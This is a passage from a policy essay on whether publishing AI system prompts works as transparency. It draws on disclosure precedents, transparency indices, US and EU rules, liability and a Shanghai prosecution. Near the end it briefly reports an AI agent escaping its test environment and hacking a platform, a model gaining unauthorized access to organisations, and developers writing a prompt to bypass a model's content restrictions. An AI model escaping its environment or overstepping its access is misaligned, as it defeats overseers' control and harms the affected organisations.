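Customers couldn't have caused this by switching suppliers, so the pressure must have come from somewhere else. Perhaps residents complained to local politicians, or managers disliked having to mail a list of their failures to every household in town. The reports added public scrutiny to a system that already had limits and a state regulator able to enforce them. One reason for caution is that suppliers collect many of the water samples themselves, so a nervous supplier might have taken more care over sampling as well as over the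 water.

This is probably the most encouraging case for publishing prompts, because it suggests that disclosure can work on a company even when its customers can't switch to another. But each water report compared the supplier's results with legal limits, so a customer who knew no chemistry could see when the supplier had broken a rule. The line about Alder comes with no such limit. The water reports were also delivered to customers' homes, whereas users have to look for Claude's published prompt.

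### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations by named hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for risk to be fair to surgeons with sicker patients. Roughly speaking, they predicted from medical records how many of a surgeon's patients would die, divided the actual number by the prediction, and multiplied the result by the state's average death rate.

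Adjusting for patients' risk works only if the records contain everything the surgeon can see. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2 percent risk of death, and has another ten who are frail. The risk estimated from the frail patients' records is 5 percent, but the surgeon can tell that it is really 15 percent.

- If the surgeon operates on everyone, the records predict 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 deaths, but on average 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3 patients die. With a state average of 2.5 percent, the published rate is 2.5 × 3.3/2.3, or about 3.6 percent.
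- If the surgeon turns the frail patients away, the prediction and the average number of deaths are both 1.8, and the published rate is 2.5 percent.

A surgeon can turn a poor result into an average one, without becoming more skilled, by refusing ten patients who might have benefited from surgery.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether publishing report cards on bypass surgery changed which patients surgeons and hospitals treated. They used national records for elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes in other states. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as patients who had bypass surgery, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on could not affect who had a heart attack. After the report cards were introduced,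 bypass patients in the two states were healthier before their operations than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that surgeons and hospitals were avoiding the sickest patients.

The report cards did improve the matching of patients with hospitals. But overall, care cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients, at least in the short run. Leslie, who had studied the restaurant grades, similarly warned in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the grading criteria weren't the right ones.

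The surgeons' case suggests that companies could game any score for prompts. If buyers or officials started to rely on a count of protective sentences, such as the one in AISPA, companies could raise their scores by adding sentences. That would be much easier than refusing patients is for surgeons, and it might not affect anyone's safety. Publishing raw prompts without a score would give companies less reason to do this, but it would also make the prompts harder for readers to judge.

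### One or two shoppers in a thousand

According to the "informed minority" hypothesis in economics, a few careful readers can protect all buyers in a competitive market. The hypothesis holds that a seller usually can't offer careful buyers one contract and careless buyers another, so if enough careful buyers leave because of a bad term, the seller drops it for everyone.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) measured how large this minority is by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Opening it took only a click, so Bakos and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading and understanding the agreement.

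Suppose the kitchenware shop has 100,000 customers a year, and two in every thousand, or 200 people, open its prompt. If all of them object to the line about Alder and stop shopping there, and each is worth $15 in profit, the shop loses $3,000. It will keep the line if Alder pays more than that. In practice not all of them would leave, so the loss would probably be smaller.

Prompts may attract more curiosity than licences because they are newer and sometimes funny, but they are also long. They are less useful to read in one respect, because readers have to trust that the company's product uses the published prompt. Readers of a licence can be fairly sure they have the right document, since the company will rely on it in a dispute.

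### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have generalised from results like these. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that lawmakers misunderstand what people want. Most people would rather have advice, or a product that is good enough without any study, than study every loan, operation and software licence. Disclosures are often too long and difficult, and even a short one competes with all the others people see in a day. Ho and colleagues quote Ben-Shahar and Schneider's verdict that disclosure has been a "spectacular failure".

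Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and few people object to it. Disclosure can then replace a rule that would have protected people, and a company can defend a harsh term by pointing out that it was disclosed. If a shop's AI assistant recommends the wrong kettle, the owner might say that the assistant's instruction was published on the website. Neumann and colleagues also worried about officials relying on prompts and neglecting better remedies.

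Even these critics once treated the Los Angeles grades as a good example of simplification, although they later doubted that illness had fallen. Their argument is strongest against long texts aimed at ordinary consumers. A published system prompt is a long text, so they would expect most users to ignore it.

The best answer is that most users don't need to read it, because intermediaries can read it for them. Fung and colleagues give several examples:

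- Environmental groups turned technical data on toxic emissions into rankings of factories that people could search by postcode.
- Research groups put campaign donations into searchable websites.
- Some large employers analysed hospital safety data and ranked hospitals and doctors.

An intermediary also changes the shop's incentives, because one of the 200 readers might be a journalist whose article could reach all 100,000 customers. This mechanism is different from the informed minority, and it can work when almost nobody opens the document.

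But intermediaries need funding and have their own interests. Fung and colleagues note that a local environmental group may exaggerate a threat to attract members. Redact had a commercial interest in criticising WhatsApp, though anyone could check the text it found. Intermediaries also need material they can condense. Factories are easy to rank by tonnes of a chemical, but ranking companies by the wording of their prompts takes many disputable decisions, as AISPA shows.

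An intermediary's verdict must also reach people when they are choosing. Yelp could do this because people already used it to pick restaurants. Willison's readers are mostly interested in software, so someone buying another kind of product, such as a kettle, is unlikely to consult him first.

### How AI companies respond to a transparency score

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies, giving one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose, such as the size of the training data, the energy used, and how users can report problems. Two researchers score each item independently, and the company can then respond.

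The average score in 2025 was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Much of the drop may come from stricter questions, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were completely new. The set of companies also changed. But some companies did withdraw information, which they can do at any time when disclosure is voluntary. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

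The index has a separate indicator for system prompts. A company earns the point by publishing the full, verbatim prompt for at least one channel, such as its own chat app, and explaining where it uses that prompt. Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the index, includes a sample answer in its score sheet, the *xAI Transparency Report*. The sample is a one-sentence prompt describing a helpful, accurate and "policy‐compliant" assistant. A company can therefore earn the point with a sentence that tells readers almost nothing, and it doesn't have to prove that its product uses the prompt.

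xAI got the point for its GitHub repository. It scored only 14 overall, level with the image company Midjourney at the bottom of the table. It got no points for its policies on reporting security incidents and misuse, for a body that reviews models before release, or for whistleblower protection. (It had promised employees protection from retaliation, but hadn't explained how it would investigate their reports.) It also had no stated policy on whether it would take legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI shared nothing about its training data or its models' risks.

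Many of the missing items would help someone act on a prompt. A reader who finds a worrying line in xAI's repository would want to know where to report it, who inside the company has to consider it, and whether testing Grok could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic, the other regular publisher of chatbot prompts, scored 46, so a company that publishes its prompts isn't necessarily secretive about everything else. But xAI publishes its prompts and is still among the least open companies in the industry.

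The index also provides some evidence that scoring companies gets them to disclose more. In 2024, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the reports they prepared for it. In 2025, their scores rose by almost ten points on average after they saw their first scores and replied. However, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to prepare a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. Unlike restaurants in Los Angeles, a company that expects a bad grade can decline to take part.

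The highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to other businesses. IBM got 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Including Amazon's 39, the group averaged 68, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risk when they build it into a product. The groups are small, and IBM may care more about openness than its competitors do. But the pattern fits the action cycle, since a bank choosing a supplier can read a technical document, compare it with a rival's and take a large contract elsewhere.

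These scores measure disclosure, so even a perfect score would leave most of the action cycle untested. They don't show that IBM's models behave better than xAI's, or that any company changed its models because of the index.

### What the successful cases had in common

The cases differ in many ways, but three conditions separate the more successful disclosures from the rest. Readers could compare the disclosed measure with a competitor's or with a fixed limit. Someone outside the company checked the measure or had the power to. Readers could also go elsewhere, or someone could penalise the company.

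| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Outside check | What could follow from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | A, B or C | County inspectors | Customers eat elsewhere | Higher scores, more revenue for A grades, disputed effect on illness |
| Mailed water reports | Results against legal limits | State regulators | Complaints and enforcement | Fewer violations |
| Surgeons' report cards | Adjusted death rates | State agencies | Patients choose another hospital | Better matching, but worse outcomes for sicker patients |
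| Hospital error reports | No reliable definition of an error | Very difficult | Little, for most patients | No clear improvement by 2004 |
| Software licences | None | Not needed, since the text is the contract | Shoppers buy another product | Hardly anyone looks |
| Published prompts | None across companies | None as a routine | Users switch, or the press reports it | Few measured effects |

These cases are few, and it's easy to find a pattern once the results are known. The surgeons' report cards met all three conditions and still did harm, because surgeons could improve their published figures without improving their work. The three conditions therefore aren't sufficient, and a useful measure also has to be hard to manipulate.

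Published prompts are a poor basis for comparing models, because the same sentence can have different effects in different models. A reader can more safely compare a prompt with the same company's previous version, as reporters did with Grok's. A dated history of a company's prompts is therefore more useful than a single prompt, though it doesn't help anyone choose between Grok and Claude.

Health inspectors set the grade a restaurant posts in its window, but Anthropic and xAI choose which prompt text to publish, and nobody routinely checks it.

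Only some people who read a system prompt can switch to another product. Someone who dislikes a free chatbot's prompt can switch in a minute, but most competitors keep their prompts secret, so the new chatbot may be worse. A business can ask several suppliers for their prompts before it signs a contract. An employee whose company has chosen an assistant, or a customer who has to use WhatsApp's support chatbot to recover an account, has no alternative, like a household with one water supplier. Disclosure can help them only through complaints, publicity or a regulator.

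Prompts are also easy to manipulate, since a company can move an awkward instruction elsewhere in the prompt stack.

Under Cofone and Strandburg's approach, the shop could report how often the assistant recommends each brand. This figure would meet the conditions better than the prompt does. If an independent tester produced it with questions the shop couldn't predict, and the shop displayed it next to each recommendation, a customer could understand it in seconds, compare it with another shop's and buy elsewhere. The prompt would still be useful as part of the record behind the figure, because Fung and colleagues don't count a rating as transparency unless people who doubt it can examine the underlying facts.

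## What governments ask for and what can be enforced

Governments that have asked for system prompts have mostly done so as customers or safety regulators. Under the main American and European rules, companies give the text to officials and can keep it from everyone else.

### American purchasing rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. Read literally, this exception permits a slanted instruction that users can easily see, so a developer could partly defend such an instruction by disclosing it.

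The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and purchasing, to write guidance that would let vendors show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the word "or", a vendor can hand over test results and keep its prompt secret. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a citizen who thinks an agency has bought a biased chatbot can't sue under it.

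Russell Vought, OMB's director, issued the guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Every agency buying a language model must request four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. The system prompt is in a second, optional list for agencies that need more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot. That list also includes content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules.

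The memorandum covers more of the prompt stack than most rules do. If a reseller adds its own system prompt or filters to somebody else's model, the agency can ask about those too. If the contractor behind the kitchenware shop's assistant sold a federal agency a similar one for ordering supplies, the agency could ask for the contractor's page of instructions. But Vought acknowledges that what the agency learns about the underlying model will depend on whether the model's maker cooperates.

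The Energy Department's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turns this into a contract requirement. If the government asks, a contractor must provide information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A summary might satisfy that wording, and a contractor could leave the line about Alder out of it.

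The clause is stricter about behaviour. The contractor must test for political bias, using pairs of matched prompts where feasible, and must normally check every year that the system still complies. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings if they are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. System prompts aren't on that list, although a prompt edit that changed a safety policy would presumably count.

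If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future buyers or terminate the contract. Under the executive order, the contractor also pays for removing the system after a termination. These are consequences in Bovens's sense, and the department can question the contractor before it imposes them. But the letter excludes management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its national laboratories. OMB's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

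### A report to the European regulator

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers to health, safety, rights or society. Companies can sign a voluntary code that sets out how to comply. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires each signatory to report on its model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must specify how the company intends the model to behave, which includes "providing the system prompt" (Measure 7.1).

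The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office can allow a short delay. The company may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary has to describe the risks and safeguards in general terms but needn't include the prompt. OpenAI and Google, which signed the Code, can therefore comply without publishing anything about their chatbots' prompts. The Future of Life Institute prints Measure 7.1 above its record of which companies publish prompts, so a reader could easily think that companies that don't are breaking the Code.

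The term "the system prompt" is ambiguous because one model can run in many products with different prompts. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the company must provide the prompts for all its own products that use the model. Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when someone tried to force a partisan answer, but its API prompt had no such line. A regulator who saw only the chat prompt might overestimate how well xAI had guarded against manipulation.

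Chan doubts that the Code covers prompts written by other businesses, because a model's maker can't foresee them before release. On that reading, the kitchenware shop would have no obligation to the AI Office under Measure 7.1. The measure is also meant for assessing systemic risks, so an official reading a prompt under it would be looking for weaknesses in the safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks, not a preference for one brand of kettle. The Code defines a system prompt as only the text that the model receives before a conversation begins, which leaves out instructions fetched partway through, like those hidden in WhatsApp's help pages.

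Under this definition, a system prompt is text that the company provides to the model, so Chan concludes that the prompt in the report must match the one in use. The AI Office could ask the company whether they match, compare the reported text with extracted copies, or request records of how the company prevents unauthorised edits. None of these would reliably catch a company that lied, and the Code doesn't require attestation.

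A signatory must update its report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model's tendencies have changed materially. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. If a company edited its prompt as often as xAI did in July 2025, it might have to report each edit, or it could cover them all in one six-month update, depending largely on which edits it considered material.

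The Code's rules on serious incidents may lead companies to disclose more. After such an incident, the company must analyse the root cause and describe the inputs that contributed to the model's output. If Grok's posts praising Hitler had counted as a serious incident, xAI would have had to tell the AI Office about the old instructions that its software had added. Its final report would have been due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is arguable whether the posts would have counted, because the Code's categories include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, but not offensive speech as such.

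### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office couldn't enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and documents and obtain access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Breaking the Code isn't itself an offence, but it makes it harder for a company to show that it obeys the Act. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, so if the AI Office formally asked for a prompt, the company could be fined for sending a false one, even if the real one was harmless.

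Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could go further and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The EU's AI Office has so far mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions. Boursorama reported that dozens of companies received requests (*IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026), and Euractiv reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). None of these accounts mentions system prompts.

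In October, Euronews reported that some of the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents.

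The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to increase the number of staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a Commission official said the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. With so few staff, the Office is unlikely to read every version of every prompt, especially while it is investigating escaped agents.

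### Missing versions and missing tests

Other governments have issued guidance with no penalties. Neumann and colleagues found that the UK's ethics framework for public-sector AI, updated in December 2025, advises teams to document their system prompts. A draft testing guide from Singapore suggests checking how a system prompt affects data leaks and unnecessary refusals. Singapore has since introduced a voluntary "Chatbot Info Card" for consumer chatbots, which covers capabilities, limitations, safety measures, data practices and ways to complain, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore issues voluntary transparency guidelines for AI chatbots*. A customer could find this card more useful than a system prompt, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal an instruction to favour Alder.

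The American and European instruments compare as follows. None of them requires a company to show its prompt to the public.

| Instrument | Who provides the prompt | Who receives it | Are edits covered? | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Vendors that choose it as evidence | The agency buying the model | Not mentioned | Termination, with removal costs charged to the vendor |
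| Memorandum M-26-04 | Vendors, if the agency asks | The agency buying the model | Agencies should consider requiring updates when vendors add components | Lost payment or termination |
| Energy Department clause | Contractors on request, perhaps only as a description | The department | Notice of some material changes, with prompts not named | Withheld payment, suspension or termination |
| Measure 7.1 of the EU Code | Signatories with the most capable models | The AI Office | When the company updates its report | Possible fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |

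Neumann and colleagues criticise both the American and European approaches for treating a prompt as a fixed document. They object that the EU Code doesn't require a record of prompt versions or a new evaluation when a prompt changes. They also object that OMB's memorandum lists prompts separately from evaluations and doesn't require anyone to test whether a prompt works, which encourages the compliance illusion.

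The criticism of the Code is a little too strong. If a company updated its report because of a new prompt, the report's changelog would record the prompt, and a deliberate change that undermines the safety case requires a new risk assessment before release. But the company decides whether an edit is that important, and small edits can have large effects that nobody predicted, as Grok's did. The Code is better than the memorandum on testing because it requires evaluations and gives the evaluators the prompt. The Energy Department's clause, which came later, partly fills the American gap with its yearly checks.

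The Australian government has set stricter rules for itself. In a trial that uses language models to evaluate procurement applications, its Digital Transformation Agency planned to put prompts, models and data under change control so that it could reproduce and defend its results. Governments could require the same of companies without making them publish anything.

Someone who favours confidential disclosure could reply that these gaps matter less when the reader has legal powers. An official can demand the current version of an outdated prompt, and can order tests or ask for the tool descriptions if the prompt looks neutral but the answers don't. A member of the public who reads Anthropic's website can't do any of this. The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic support this argument, because it asked for more when it found their voluntary disclosures inadequate.

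This argument is convincing for dangers that take expertise and access to find, but it assumes that officials check for them, and officials check only for what their rules cover. There is also reason to want publicity, since the water reports mailed in Massachusetts seem to have reduced violations that a regulator could already punish.

### When a published prompt is false

No law discussed so far applies to the system prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish by choice. A company could still be liable for publishing a false one, but there is no known case against a company for doing so. The closest precedent is probably the privacy policy. Many American websites posted one before any law required it, and since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action against companies that broke the promises in their policies.

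The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The company needn't have intended to deceive. Suppose the kitchenware shop posts a neutral prompt as "the complete instructions for our assistant" while the assistant runs on the version with the Alder line. The statement is specific and false, and it would matter to someone choosing a kettle. If Alder was paying for the recommendation, hiding the payment might be deceptive even if the shop had published no prompt.

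xAI's missing instructions in July 2025 would be a harder case. The company said that they got into Grok's input by accident, which wouldn't be a complete defence under the FTC's test. But the FTC would have to show that xAI had led people to believe the published text was complete and that reasonable users cared. A company can also protect itself by promising less, as Anthropic does when it says that some chats use other versions of its prompt. The law therefore puts the most risk on a company that makes the clearest promise, and a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing at all.

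The penalty for a first deception may also be light. The FTC usually obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. State attorneys general enforce similar laws, some of which allow fines for a first offence, and in some states customers can sue.

Securities law protects investors. The main American rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. A hidden instruction about kettles would hardly matter to someone investing in a large AI company. A secret political instruction might matter if the company had told investors that its chatbot was neutral and if the instruction put government contracts at risk. In 2024, two investment advisers,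 Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges, unrelated to prompts, that their marketing had exaggerated their use of AI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has limited relevance to system prompts. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

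SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with biological weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. A published prompt that falsely included a ban on helping with such weapons might break the law, but one that hid political bias, flattery or paid recommendations almost certainly wouldn't. The law also doesn't require companies to publish their system prompts.

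A company would probably take a greater legal risk by giving a false system prompt to a federal agency as a contractor than by posting the same text on its website. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes materially false claims for payment, and Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant transparency requirements as material to payment. Courts decide for themselves what is material, so the label in the contract doesn't settle the question.

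### Employees who know about a hidden instruction

Often only someone inside the company could show that a published prompt is false. Under the False Claims Act, an employee can bring a case on the government's behalf and normally receives between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. This is close to the reward that AI Futures wanted, but it applies only when the government has paid for the model.

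SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law without retaliation, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. An engineer who noticed a secret instruction to favour the owner's political views would struggle to use these protections.

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, anonymously if they wish (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside the company can use a separate complaint tool for AI systems that the Office supervises (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Both tools are for breaches of the AI Act, so a report that a company had published a false system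 prompt would have to identify a duty under the Act that the company had broken. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks as a sign of a healthy company culture, which is weaker than a direct promise not to retaliate.

### A prosecution in Shanghai

The clearest known case built on a system prompt is a criminal case in which publication of the prompt played no part. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of Alien Chat, an app that offered AI companions, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. The developers had used somebody else's model, and the court found that they had written and revised the system prompt to bypass the model's restrictions on sexual content. A higher court heard their appeal in January 2026.

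The prompt helped the prosecution as evidence of what the developers wanted. It is weaker evidence of what caused any particular reply, since the model's training and the users' messages also contributed. A court could test this by rerunning the conversations without the disputed lines, as the shop could with its kettle line. Without such a test, a judge might hold developers responsible for a sentence that had little effect, or acquit developers whose harmless-looking prompt had a large effect.

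### Officials who want a different answer

A government that can read a prompt can also ask for changes to it. Neumann and colleagues warn that officials could use purchasing or regulatory power to make companies add, weaken or remove instructions. They also note that a company may apply one government's wording in every country because that is simpler. The company also has less reason to refuse a request to change a prompt, because a prompt is much easier to change than a model.

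Executive Order 14319 shows how a neutrality rule can be one-sided. It names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists examples ranging from critical race theory to "unconscious bias". A vendor that wanted a contract might remove a line about treating racial groups fairly from its system prompt, even if the line made the answers more accurate. The wording became more even-handed as officials put the order into practice. Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to diversity, and the Department of Energy forbids a system to favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. But an agency head can still cite the order's original definition.

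China requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company could write part of this requirement into its system prompt, and a regulator who inspected the prompt would be checking that it instructed the model to censor.

Confidential disclosure is weakest when a government is pressing a company to change its model's behavior, because the official who receives the prompt may be the one applying the pressure. If the company publishes its prompt with a dated history, outsiders can at least see that a political instruction was added the week after a meeting with a minister. They won't know who asked for it, and a careful official would instead ask for the change to be made in training or in a filter, where the published prompt wouldn't show it.

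Compulsory publication could also conflict with the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated free-speech rights by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A law that forced a company to publish the instructions it gives its chatbot on political subjects might face the same objection. Agencies can avoid much of this problem by requiring disclosure in their contracts, but that requirement covers only companies that want the government's business.
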